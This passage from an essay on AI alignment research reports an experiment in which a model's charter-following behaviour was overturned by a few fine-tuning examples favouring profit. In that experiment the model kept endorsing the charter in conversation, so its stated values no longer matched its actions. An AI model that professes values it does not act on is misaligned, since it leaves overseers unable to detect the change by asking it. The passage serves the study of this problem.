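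Later training can easily override such lessons. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They gave a model documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of rules, even when another ship is cheaper. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the ship favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. If 164 of the examples favoured profit over the charter, it did so only 13 percent of the time. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

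This experiment was not about doom, but it weakens the argument that warnings will bring about the disaster they predict. If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of documents, a few pessimistic essays are unlikely to determine how a model behaves after all its later training. The result equally weakens the case for making AI safe by training it on uplifting stories.

None of these experiments involved a superintelligence. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports Hubinger's worry that the problem may get far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AI, because people have written much darker things about superhuman AI than about chatbots.
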